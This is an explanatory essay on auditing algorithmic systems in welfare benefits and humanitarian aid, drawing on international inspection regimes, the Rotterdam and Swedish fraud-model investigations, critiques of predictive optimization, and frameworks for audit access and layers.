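The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks states' nuclear declarations against its inspectors' measurements. The inspectors visit plants, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. Under a similar system for benefits, a government would declare its AI models and their error rates, and foreign inspectors would test the declaration on a sample of claims. Few governments would want foreign officials reading their citizens' benefit files, and some citizens would object too.

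The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits whether each state has the laws, inspectors and licensing procedures to supervise its own airlines, but doesn't inspect the airlines itself. After a 2015 audit found serious faults in how Thailand licensed airlines, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand rechecked its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017. Huang also credits a milder rule, that states must notify ICAO when they depart from its standards, with creating a culture of compliance.

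In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for civilian AI. An international body would certify countries rather than companies, after checking that each enforced minimum standards, and members would refuse certain AI-related imports from uncertified countries. For public services, the body could check whether a country has an independent auditor with the power to examine a fraud-detection model, and whether the auditor uses that power, without anyone from abroad needing to see a claimant's file. Donors would also be warned about countries where the president controls the audit office.

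An international agency would have difficulty penalizing a country it did not certify. Thailand had a strong reason to repair its aviation regulator because Thai airlines needed to land in Tokyo and Seoul. A benefits department does not need permission from abroad to pay or refuse its own citizens, so an uncertified country might suffer only some embarrassment.

**WHO prequalification** started in 2001 with medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. Many countries could not test every cheap generic drug on offer, so WHO assesses the manufacturer's data and inspects its sites for them. WHO cannot fine a manufacturer, but UN agencies and other large buyers rely on its list, so removal is a serious penalty. In 2004 WHO removed several Indian HIV medicines after inspectors found faults in the studies that compared them with the original drugs. Some returned to the list later.

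**ISO** writes standards and leaves the checking to accredited certifiers. National accreditation bodies evaluate one another and accept one another's decisions, so a certificate can be recognized abroad without a treaty. This model is the easiest to extend to AI, and ISO has already done so with ISO/IEC 42001. But companies can easily deceive certifiers. For years TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, approved the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court later ruled that certifiers in TÜV Rheinland's position had no general duty to test the implants.

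### Lessons from arms control

Most research on an international AI agency draws on arms control, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge a state's nuclear programme, and looks for an equivalent of each in the development of AI models and in the computing power behind them. It considers how technically difficult each tool would be, whether it needs cooperation between countries, who would want it and how soon it could start. The paper takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI".

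Many of the IAEA's tools depend on measuring nuclear material, which limits how many could help with AI in the near future. Krawec discusses three that do not face the same prospects:

| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | A public collection of news, research, company announcements and leaks about AI models | High | Researchers can build it without anyone's consent |
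| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more about computing power, safety tests and outside audits | Medium | It depends on the companies' goodwill |
| Inventory of nuclear material | A confidential list of the hardware in each data centre | Low | It needs a central body with the power to demand the list |

The inventory gets a low rating for political rather than technical reasons. Data centre operators know what chips they have, but no international body can make them hand over the list.

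For welfare and aid, the database looks the most useful of the three. It could collect tenders, contracts, court rulings and documents released under freedom of information laws. Analysts could then compare these with what governments report. Such a comparison might have shown that New York's inventory left out the facial recognition used by its motor vehicle department. The IAEA's database suggests that maintaining one takes fairly little work. Software gathers new items twice a day, and each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour checking them.

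A hardware inventory would be almost useless here, because a proxy means test can run on a laptop. The equivalent would be a register of models. National governments can already require their own agencies to fill one in, though agencies may not do so, as happened with the Dutch register.

Krawec also recommends the IAEA's practice of checking a state's reports against inspectors' findings and open sources. Auditors of any system could do the same. For a benefits model, they could compare the department's figures with a sample of refused claims and with the problems that welfare advisers report.

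*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. The data come from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. International institutions provided inspectors 4.9% of the time in these treaties and 47.4% of the time in treaties with more members. Mutual inspection is hard to organise among many countries, and a neutral inspector's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

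They also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom the parties sent to each other. But every clause that protected a country's right to watch another by satellite or similar means came from a treaty between two countries.

These figures describe how governments designed their treaties and don't measure how well the treaties worked. Even among the larger treaties, fewer than half provided for institutional inspectors. The findings support the modest conclusion that an AI treaty with many members would probably need its own inspectors.

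Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of data such as electricity use and chip exports, with visits when something looks wrong. They would also let unusual data trigger an inspection automatically. Under existing treaties, a state can demand a special inspection of another, but states tend not to when the suspect has a powerful ally. Automatic triggers would suit benefits systems well. For example, if more than a set share of appeals succeeded, an audit could begin without a minister or department head requesting it.

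### Why the nuclear analogy fails for benefits

Nuclear inspectors have a great advantage over anyone who audits a benefits model, because uranium does not vanish. A plant's books have to balance:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 103 kg, they have 2 kg to explain. Part of the gap may be measurement error, but they know what size of gap would be alarming because the IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb.

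An aid agency's accounts can be in order even if its formula for choosing recipients fails. The agency may have planned to pay 10,000 families, paid that many, and kept a receipt for every payment. The poor families the formula missed do not appear in these records, so an inspector has to go and look for them among the people who got nothing.

The harm also depends on where the agency uses the formula. A formula that treats a metal roof as a sign of wealth may work tolerably in a district where only richer families can afford one. In a district where a charity gave out metal roofing sheets after a flood, the same formula would exclude many of the poorest families. An inspector who studied only the formula would miss this difference.

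Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a related problem with powerful AI. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it proves a violation, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They also point to pay and how fast AI changes, which are both smaller problems for audits of public services. Inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But auditing a proxy means test requires a good statistician and a survey team, not one of those engineers. The test's formula may also stay the same for years while the population changes.

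Most proposals for an "IAEA for AI" would not cover a system as small as a welfare fraud model. According to Wasil's *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), they generally concern the safe development of advanced AI, and some would track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, likes the idea and thinks chip supply chains are easier to monitor than nuclear ones. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, however, Brundage argues that inspectors could probably track the ten largest data centres, but would find the hundred largest much harder and the thousand largest harder still.

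Advocates could reply that aid workers and officials increasingly use the big companies' models, so central testing would help them too. Such testing would catch some faults, such as poor performance in Somali or Dari, but it could not show whether an agency in a particular camp had used the model to rank families fairly.

Governments also have less reason to agree to inspections of AI in public services than to inspections of nuclear plants. A country accepts nuclear inspectors partly because it wants its neighbours inspected too, but Britain and the Netherlands would gain no security from inspections of each other's benefits systems. Benefit claimants have the most to gain, but they don't take part in treaty negotiations.

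### Inspection without enforcement in Iran and Syria

Even in its own field, the IAEA can only report what it finds. Thirteen of the 35 seats on its board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer a state to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

In Iran this worked for a while. An exiled opposition group, not the inspectors, exposed the secret programme in 2002. The IAEA then investigated and established that Iran had broken its obligations. Sanctions and years of negotiation led to the deal of 2015, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA's reports showed that Iran was still complying. As American sanctions tightened, Iran began to break the limits.

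In June 2025 the IAEA's board again declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel started bombing the next day, the United States joined later that month, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. Brundage points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings, and that this did not prevent the bombing.

In Syria, inspectors got less access and less support. Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in 2007. IAEA inspectors visited the following year and found traces of uranium, but Syria did not let them return. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been an undeclared reactor, and its board referred Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Chemical weapons inspectors had a similar experience. Their organisation suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but the Security Council blocked stricter measures, and Russia,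 which has a veto there, had pledged to support Syria, according to Wasil.

These inspections at least gave governments the same facts to argue from, though in both Iran and Syria, powerful countries decided what happened next. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, a member, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

An international finding about a benefits system would carry even less weight, since the Security Council will not impose sanctions over wrongly refused advance payments. It would be useful mainly within the country, where a claimant's lawyer could cite it in court and an opposition politician could read it out in parliament. The government could ignore it if the country had neither free courts nor a real opposition.

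### Prequalification for aid-targeting software

Aid is different because donors pay for much of it and can refuse to fund a bad system. This makes WHO's scheme for medicines the most promising of the four models for aid agencies. The example below uses an imaginary scheme and made-up numbers to show how this model might work for software that picks households for cash aid.

First, a group of large donors agrees to pay for targeting software only if it is on a shared list. Without this promise, suppliers would have little reason to apply. A supplier then submits its software with a description of the training data, the intended use and the known weaknesses. Assessors also visit the supplier to check how it tests updates, similar to the way WHO inspects factories.

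Next, the assessors run the software on survey data the supplier has never seen, from households whose true consumption is known. They then calculate the software's exclusion error.

Suppose the data cover 1,000 households, of which 300 are in need. The software picks 300 households, but only 200 of them are in need. It has missed 100 of the 300 households in need, an exclusion error of 33%. The scheme allows 35%, so the software passes the first test.

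Under the scheme's second test, no group's exclusion error may exceed 1.25 times the overall figure. Widows head 60 of the 300 households in need, and the software missed 27 of those 60, or 45%. This is 1.35 times the overall error, so the software fails, and the supplier must improve it and apply again.

When a version of the software passes, the list would give its version number and the conditions in which it passed, such as rural districts with survey data less than two years old. The software would need another check wherever an agency used it. A listing for a medicine needs less detail about conditions, because a tablet contains the same dose in Kenya as in Bangladesh.

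For this local check, the agency surveys a random sample of 400 households, including families that the software rejected. If 120 of them are in need and the software missed 48 of those, the exclusion error is 40%. With only 120 households in need, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true figure could be 31%, which passes, or 49%, which is far too high. To narrow the margin to 5 points, the agency would have to survey about 1,230 households. A small charity could not afford that, so donors would have to pay for the survey along with the software.

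The scheme also needs a procedure for failures discovered later. Local results and complaints would go back to the assessors, who could suspend a version everywhere if the same fault appeared in several countries. If a suspension came during a food crisis, an aid agency using the software would have to keep paying the families already on its list, look for those it had missed and choose the next group by another method.

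Two problems would remain even if donors liked the plan. First, an agency's or ministry's own analysts build many targeting formulas for a single country, so there is no supplier to apply. The agency could submit its own formula, and a UN agency could do so voluntarily without giving up its legal immunity, but a scheme designed for a few dozen products might then face hundreds of formulas. Second, software changes far more often than medicines. If every update needed a full assessment, the list would always be out of date, but if none did, a supplier could get one version approved and sell another. The assessors would probably have to rerun the central tests automatically for each update and save visits for major changes.

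Finding a host organisation would be easier than finding the money. The shared audit body that SAFE AI's designers want could run the list and would not need a treaty to start. The scheme would mostly not cover national benefits systems, because rich countries pay for their own, so no donor can threaten to withdraw funding.

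## The case for uninvited investigation and for refusing some systems

An accredited firm needs a client, a state audit office needs a law, and an international agency would need a treaty. Journalists, researchers and campaigners can investigate without any of these. The organisation they investigate does not choose them, pay them or decide what they look at. Some critics want governments and aid agencies to refuse certain systems instead of auditing them.

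### Working without permission

Outside researchers have mostly audited websites. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of public algorithms, including 25 of search engines, 12 of advertising and eight of recommendations. Anyone can type a query into a search engine, and researchers can create fake users to compare what a site shows them. They can't test a benefits office's model this way, because a researcher who filed fake claims to find out which ones it flagged could face prosecution and would probably never see the scores.

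Investigators of welfare systems start with documents. Lighthouse Reports (2023), a non-profit newsroom, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests across a dozen countries for training data, model files and code. If an agency hands over the model, investigators can run it on their own computers. They invent a person's profile, change one fact, such as her age, and see how the score changes.

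Investigators may be able to reconstruct a calculation even if the agency hands over only a scoring sheet. In Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, reporters spent four months obtaining a Dutch fraud scorecard and the internal emails about it. Their partners traced the developers, who confirmed that another program, DPS-Matrix, used the same calculation. The scorecard had officially gone out of use in 2020, but several municipalities still had DPS-Matrix. If an auditor had asked them only about the scorecard, they might have truthfully said they had dropped it, and the auditor could have missed the same calculation in DPS-Matrix.

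Lawyers and welfare advisers can supply investigators with cases. A claimant knows only about her own refusal, while an adviser who sees fifty refusals may notice that the office keeps querying the same kind of tenancy. Users sometimes find such patterns themselves. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how Twitter users discovered that its image-cropping software favoured white faces, although the company had tested it for bias. Those users could see the cropped pictures, but benefit claimants usually don't know that a model has scored them, so they need someone else to connect their cases to it.

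### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 Rotterdam used a machine learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. The model used 315 facts about each person, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, to produce a score between 0 and 1. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year, according to *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the technical account of Lighthouse's investigation by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues. Some people had to produce bank statements, and others had home visits from investigators who reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

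The city's own auditors examined the model first. Its internal audit department advised on the model in February 2021, and the independent city audit office reported in April. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* found that nobody could trace the ethical choices behind the model and that people called in for re-examination could not find out what part it had played. The audit office warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and bias the results, and found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city accepted all six recommendations. Within days, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group, asked the council to stop profiling people until it knew whether this was lawful.

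Lighthouse wanted to measure the bias that the audit office had warned about. Rotterdam first released the source code, the list of inputs and its own evaluations, and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. The reporters found the real records, without names, in the code behind the charts. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, points out that most municipalities are much less forthcoming.

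The reporters counted anyone whose score was in the top tenth as flagged, and ran two tests. The simple test compares real groups, and a model passes if:

P(flagged | parent) = P(flagged | not a parent)

Parents might differ from other people in age or income, so the controlled test holds everything else fixed:

P(flagged | parent, other facts) = P(flagged | not a parent, same other facts)

For the controlled test, the reporters made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a parent in one and as a non-parent in the other, and scored both. In the simple test, the flagged group contained 1.7 times as many parents as it should have. In the controlled test, the factor for parents with one child fell to 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics associated with being a parent. Being a woman made a person 1.25 times as likely to be flagged, and speaking poor Dutch made a person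 2.22 times as likely.

In the most striking result, a constructed "migrant mother" was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. Braun and colleagues built their profiles partly from characteristics they already knew raised the score, so the figure reflects an extreme case.

The model was not very accurate either. In its own evaluation, the city rated it 50% better than picking people at random. In the city's random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule. If these figures are comparable, 1,000 random checks would find about 210 people who had broken a rule, and 1,000 checks guided by the model would find about 315, so more than two-thirds of the people it picked would have broken no rule. An outside expert who saw one of the performance charts called the model "essentially random guessing", which is harsher than the city's figure supports.

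Rotterdam had written code to test for unequal treatment of groups but never ran it. *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city's public entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register, wrongly stated that the algorithm did not process age, even though the city's internal evaluations ranked age as the most important input by far. The model's training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have included about 880.

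The reporters could not establish whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others, because the city withheld the outcomes of past investigations. If young people did break the rules more often, that would explain some of the difference in scores. The difference could also reflect years in which the city had investigated young people more.

van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, write that Rotterdam discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after Lighthouse's report. The city's records give a different order of events. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a letter to the council, dates the last use of the model to 2021, well before Lighthouse published in March 2023. The city told Lighthouse that it had suspended the model after finding bias that it could not remove.

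Lighthouse's report may have had more influence on the replacement model. In January 2023 the city was still developing that model for use that year, according to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023). It planned to train the model only on randomly selected people, so that it would not inherit old biases, and to make each score explainable. The city had paused the work by the end of June, and later abandoned it because it could not rule out bias linked to origin. The timing is consistent with publicity having mattered, but the city had also promised its own auditors that it would do better.

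### Sweden's social insurance agency

Lighthouse expected Sweden to be easier because the country has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws. But the Swedish Social Insurance Agency refused nearly every request for three years. It even told reporters that figures it had already printed in its annual reports were confidential. One official accidentally copied a reporter into a message that said of him, "let's hope we are done with him!", according to Lighthouse Reports (2024).

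The reporters got their data through an earlier audit. In 2018 the ISF, an inspectorate that supervises the agency, had concluded that a model for choosing which parents to investigate did not treat people equally. The parents had claimed a benefit for time off work to look after sick children. The agency rejected the finding. Lighthouse asked the inspectorate for its data and received the dataset that the agency had refused to release. It covered 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 had been selected at random.

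The random cases made these data better than Rotterdam's in one respect. The reporters had the outcome of every investigation, so they could compare error rates. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* gives these ratios, rounded:

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of selection | Likelihood of wrongful selection if the claim had no mistakes | Share of selections that found a mistake |
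|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background | Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree | Degree | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below median income | Above median income | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

Among the people it selected, the model was right more often about those with a foreign background. But a person with a foreign background who had made no mistake was 2.4 times as likely to face an investigation. The agency could cite the first result (the last column) in its defence, and a claimant could cite the second (the column before it). Women did worse on all three measures, although they made no more mistakes than men in the random sample.

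The agency did not dispute the analysis but said that selection was no disadvantage because a human made the final decision. Parents who waited for their money during an investigation would probably still consider selection a disadvantage.

Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025 with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), that cites Lighthouse's article. The inspected agency stopped using the model that summer. In November IMY closed the case because there was no longer anything to inspect, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). IMY never ruled on whether the model had been lawful, so other agencies with similar models did not learn whether theirs were.

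The agency gave other reasons for stopping. It told Computer Weekly that it wanted to assess the model against the EU's AI Act, and that it had no plans to bring the model back because employers now send the agency data on absences. Publicity clearly led to the inspection and probably contributed to the withdrawal, but the agency's own reasons are plausible too.

### Luck, time and legal risk

The reporters got Rotterdam's training data through a clerical accident, and Sweden's from a second public body that interpreted the law more generously. A government could not plan its oversight around either route. Lighthouse approached dozens of cities, and none of the others released as much as Rotterdam.

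Even successful investigations come late. Lighthouse published its Swedish findings in 2024, using data from 2017. In Rotterdam, it tested the version of the model from 2020 and 2021, which the city had already stopped using. The work also takes money and time. Ireland increasingly charges for freedom-of-information requests. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes research by Amnesty International on Danish welfare algorithms that took almost two years. A supplier in the Danish case withheld details of its contract, citing confidentiality.

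Uninvited investigators also face legal risk. Before using the Rotterdam records, Lighthouse consulted privacy experts and media lawyers and decided to rely on the journalism exemptions in European data protection law. The city asked it to delete the data. A welfare adviser or small charity with the same records might have deleted them immediately.

Investigators also choose their targets and have an interest in a strong story. Lighthouse dealt with these problems better than many official auditors do. It had academics review its methods, stated the methods' limits and published its code so that critics could repeat the tests. Nobody outside government can repeat the checks behind the Independent Monitoring Authority's assurance about DWP's advances model.

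Public auditors made both investigations easier. Rotterdam's audit office had already described the problem, and Sweden's inspectorate held the data. Freedom-of-information law usually covers public auditors but not a private firm's working papers. A government that moved its audits to accredited firms could therefore prevent investigators from getting audit records this way, unless the contracts required the firms to release their data.

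### Audit washing

Critics call it "audit washing" when an audit makes a harmful system look acceptable. The audited organization can choose an easy measure or a lenient pass mark, or leave out its worst system, and then cite the result whenever anyone complains.

The Swedish agency designed a fairness test that could easily have this effect. It compares each group's share of the people the model selects with its share of a random sample. A group fails if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. Only groups that fail go on to a second test, which compares a group's share of all selections with its share of the correct ones and allows a gap of 10 percentage points. If a group also fails the second test, the agency's lawyers decide whether to use the model anyway.

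Lighthouse applied this procedure to the 2017 data. The only group to fail the first test was people with higher education, because their share had halved, and they passed the second. The agency would therefore have approved a model that wrongly selected people without degrees more than three times as often as people with them. Lighthouse calculated that the first test would even allow the model to select almost four times as many women as men. It isn't clear whether the agency ever used the procedure.

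Even a stricter test would not check the agency's justification for its models, which was that fraud was widespread. To estimate fraud, its staff checked a random sample of applications and found at least one wrongly paid day in 20.2% of them. The agency then counted every application with two or more wrong days as fraud, without investigating intent. By that definition, almost a quarter of the faulty applications were fraudulent. If the agency had required four wrong days, the share would have been just over 6%. An auditor hired to check the model for bias would have had no reason to examine this estimate, and could have certified the model as fair even though the agency had exaggerated the problem it was meant to address.

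Some agencies did too little auditing to be accused of audit washing. Rotterdam never ran its own bias test. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that France's family benefits agency had never audited its model for bias. Even a lenient audit would have given critics figures to reanalyse.

### The argument against predictive optimization

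The best-known argument for refusal comes from Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and then make decisions about those people based on the predictions. An example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. Their argument has five steps:

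1. Developers promise that these systems are accurate, fair and efficient. The public accepts them on that basis, so a system that breaks the promises is not legitimate.
2. Seven flaws undermine the promises.
3. The flaws arise from the ordinary steps of building and using such a model. Engineers cannot remove them without losing what made the approach attractive, such as its low cost.
4. The flaws occur in practice. The researchers examined eight important systems and found at least partial evidence of all seven flaws in each.
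5. Developers should therefore have to justify a system before anyone uses it. At present, campaigners have to prove harm afterwards.

None of the eight systems detects welfare fraud, but most of the flaws have a counterpart there:

| Flaw | Counterpart in welfare |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | An investigation can leave an honest parent without money while it lasts |
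| The data record something other than what matters | Sweden's data do not separate honest mistakes from fraud |
| The training data do not match the people scored | Rotterdam's data included hardly anyone under 27 |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | More than two-thirds of Rotterdam's checks probably found nothing |
| Errors affect some groups more than others | Sweden's model wrongly selected people with a foreign background more often |
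| People cannot contest the result | Rotterdam's recipients could not learn what part the algorithm had played |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | Agencies keep inputs secret to prevent this, which makes scores harder to contest |

The flaw about groups has a mathematical basis. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 claimants, and 200 people in group A but only 100 in group B have made a mistake. In each group, a model finds half the mistakes, and half of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 200 people in group A, 100 of them innocent, and 100 people in group B, 50 of them innocent. Its flags are equally reliable for both groups, yet it wrongly flags 12.5% of the innocent people in group A (100 of 800) and 5.6% of those in group B (50 of 900). Better code cannot remove this gap without making the flags less reliable for one group or changing the share of mistakes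 the model finds. Wang and colleagues think developers rarely explain which kind of equality they have chosen.

Wang and colleagues (2024) have weaker evidence than the five steps suggest. It is partial or circumstantial for more than half of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, which they attribute mainly to secrecy and a lack of research. They also chose prominent, well-documented systems, so the results may not hold for obscure ones. They called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in the abstract of their 2023 draft, but in the abstract of the journal version they made the narrower charge that the concerns "cause it to fail on its own terms".

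The argument also fits benefits systems imperfectly, because a fraud model mostly estimates a present fact, whether a claim is false, and a proxy means test estimates what a family consumes now. Wang and colleagues say that their criticisms apply more strongly the closer a system comes to their definition. They also discuss a rival view from Kleinberg and others, that some decisions need only a prediction. For example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, since the umbrella does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no real policy problem this simple. Choosing which claims to check comes fairly close, because a check does not change whether last month's claim was true, but it does take the claimant's time and sometimes costs them money.

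Requiring justification in advance suits welfare benefits better. Wang and colleagues want a higher standard where a public body makes the decision, people have no alternative, the consequences are severe and the system imposes a burden. A welfare fraud score meets all four conditions. Wang and colleagues list 27 questions that a developer should answer before using such a system, and an outside auditor could check the answers. Auditing is compatible with refusal here as long as the auditor can conclude that the system should not be used.

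*Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper, also argues that developers concentrate too much on accuracy. It proposes evaluating the whole system as an intervention, which for a fraud model would mean asking what happened to claimants after the agency introduced it. This would be more useful than another accuracy figure, but it generally can't be done until the agency has used the system on people.

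### Refusal in humanitarian aid

In 2026 a similar disagreement appeared in *Lancet Digital Health*. Shreenik Kundu and colleagues argued that ethical AI could help aid organisations cope with falling budgets by improving how they collect and analyse data. Patrick Vinck and Phuong Pham of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative accepted much of this but replied that the main issue is power. They asked whether affected people could understand, challenge or refuse what an agency does with their data.

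They say an AI system whose outputs determine access to aid should not go ahead unless people have a meaningful appeal and a human reviewer has clear authority to reverse the result, understands the system's limits, and can see its inputs and outputs. An agency that cannot provide real safeguards should usually not use the system.

SAFE AI lets each agency decide whether the lack of an appeals procedure is serious enough to stop a project. Vinck and Pham treat safeguards as preconditions and want enforceable legal duties to protect data. Their position would rule out a targeting formula in a camp with no working appeals procedure, even if the formula were more accurate than the method it replaced.

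They also doubt that technical checks find the worst errors. In their own evaluation, language models handled plainly stated needs such as hunger reasonably well, but did less well when fear, stigma or culture shaped what people said, as with discrimination or physical danger. An average accuracy score could hide this, because many more people may mention food than abuse.

### What takes the place of a refused system

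When an agency refuses a system, someone still has to decide which claims to check or which families to feed. Human judgement can be biased and inconsistent, and it often leaves fewer records. Rotterdam used anonymous tips and "theme" investigations before and alongside its model. A theme investigation could target, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If the city had refused the model and expanded these older methods, it would have replaced one kind of profiling with another that reporters could not have tested by running it on a laptop.

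The city chose random selection instead, at least for a time. Wang and colleagues also recommend lotteries for some decisions, along with simple published rules, models that are easier to explain, and reforms that make the benefit less scarce. By the city's figures, random selection would mean about 105 more fruitless interviews for every 1,000 checks, but the burden would no longer fall mainly on young people, mothers and people with poor Dutch. Many people would accept that trade-off, although the city argues that early checks also help recipients by correcting mistakes before debts build up.

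Sweden found another alternative in employers' records, which can show whether a parent was at work on the day she claimed to be at home with a sick child. Such a record is evidence about her own claim, while a risk score is based only on her resemblance to people whose claims contained mistakes.

The choice is harder for food aid. If an agency can feed only a third of the families in a district, a lottery may leave the hungriest with nothing. A village committee may know which families are hungriest, or it may favour its members' relatives. An agency that refuses a formula should therefore check the committee's list in the same way, by visiting a random sample of the families left out.

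## What an outside auditor can establish about a system

What an outside auditor can establish depends mainly on access, and each part of a system requires a different kind. An auditor can check from a desk whether a benefits office has legal authority to run a fraud model, but somebody has to visit households to find the poor families that an aid formula missed.

### Queries, internals, records and visits

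*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and look at the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine everything inside the model, trace how it reached a score, or retrain it to look for hidden behaviour. Grey-box access is between the two. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, source code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests.

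One kind of access cannot replace another. An auditor who has the entire model but no records cannot evaluate the data or the methods that produced it. Lighthouse's reporters were in roughly this position in Rotterdam until they found the training records by accident.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because queries produce evidence about the system itself and not just about the developer's description of it. It also argues that the results will necessarily match how the system behaves in practice, which is true only if the auditor queries the version the agency uses, with the same cut-off and input data. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

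Much of this research concerns large AI models, whose internals are hard to interpret and valuable to steal. A proxy means test, by contrast, may consist of thirty weights on a sheet of paper. An auditor who has the sheet can calculate any household's score by hand, and the agency loses no trade secret, though applicants might learn which answers to give. In welfare and aid, the model is often the easiest part to inspect. Records and staff are harder to reach. Field visits cost the most, and Casper and colleagues do not include them among their kinds of access.

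### Eight layers

An audit could cover eight layers of a system, which overlap with SAFE AI's seven domains but also include the system's purpose and legal basis.

| Layer | Evidence that settles the question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and legal basis | The law, the contract, and a comparison with a simpler method | Records and staff |
| Data and labels | The training data, and a fresh check of a sample of its labels | Records; field visits for labels about need |
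| Model performance | True outcomes for a random sample, including people the model did not pick | Queries or the model, plus outcomes; field visits in aid |
| Differences between groups | The same outcomes, split by group | As above, plus data on who belongs to which group |
| Security | Access logs, permissions and attempted break-ins | Records, staff and permission to attack the system |
| How staff use the output | Case files, observation, and test cases with known answers | Records, staff and office visits |
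| Notice and appeal | Letters, appeal files and interviews with affected people | Records and field visits |
| Monitoring after launch | Change logs, past alarms and what staff did about them | Records, staff and repeated queries |

**Purpose and legal basis.** A lawyer with the documents can usually tell whether an agency has the authority to run a system, although courts may later disagree. An auditor can assess whether the agency needs a model at all by comparing it with a simpler method. In Rotterdam, for example, an auditor could have asked whether a simple published rule would have achieved most of the model's gain over random selection, or only a little of it. A certifier working to ISO/IEC 42001 would check that the agency has a procedure for asking such questions, but would not have to answer them.

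**Data and labels.** A label is the outcome that a model learns to predict, and it may differ from what the agency cares about. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) examines maps trained on an index of household assets. A measure of consumption poverty identified 25 areas, but the asset index identified only 17 of them. A model that predicted the index perfectly would therefore have missed the other eight, and an auditor with the model and its training data could confirm its accuracy without discovering this. The models also scored better on randomly chosen test data than on whole areas held back from training, so an auditor should ask how an agency chose the test data behind its accuracy figure.

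**Security** is the layer auditors can check with the least help from the public. The Netherlands Court of Audit, for example, could find weak access controls without surveying any citizens. Testers can also try to break in, if the agency agrees. They need to look beyond the agency's own systems, because an aid agency may guard its biometric register well while a supplier keeps a poorly protected copy.

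**How staff use the output.** If staff approve 99% of a model's suggestions, they may be deferring to it, or the model may usually be right. An auditor can find out which by slipping in cases with known answers, some with a misleading score, or by giving the same files to two groups of staff and showing the score to only one. Both methods need the agency's cooperation. Old case files take less work to use, but they help only if staff wrote down why they agreed or disagreed with the model.

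**Notice and appeal.** Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, identifies five points at which a person's challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail:

- She gets no reason for the decision.
- She gets a reason but no evidence with which to check it.
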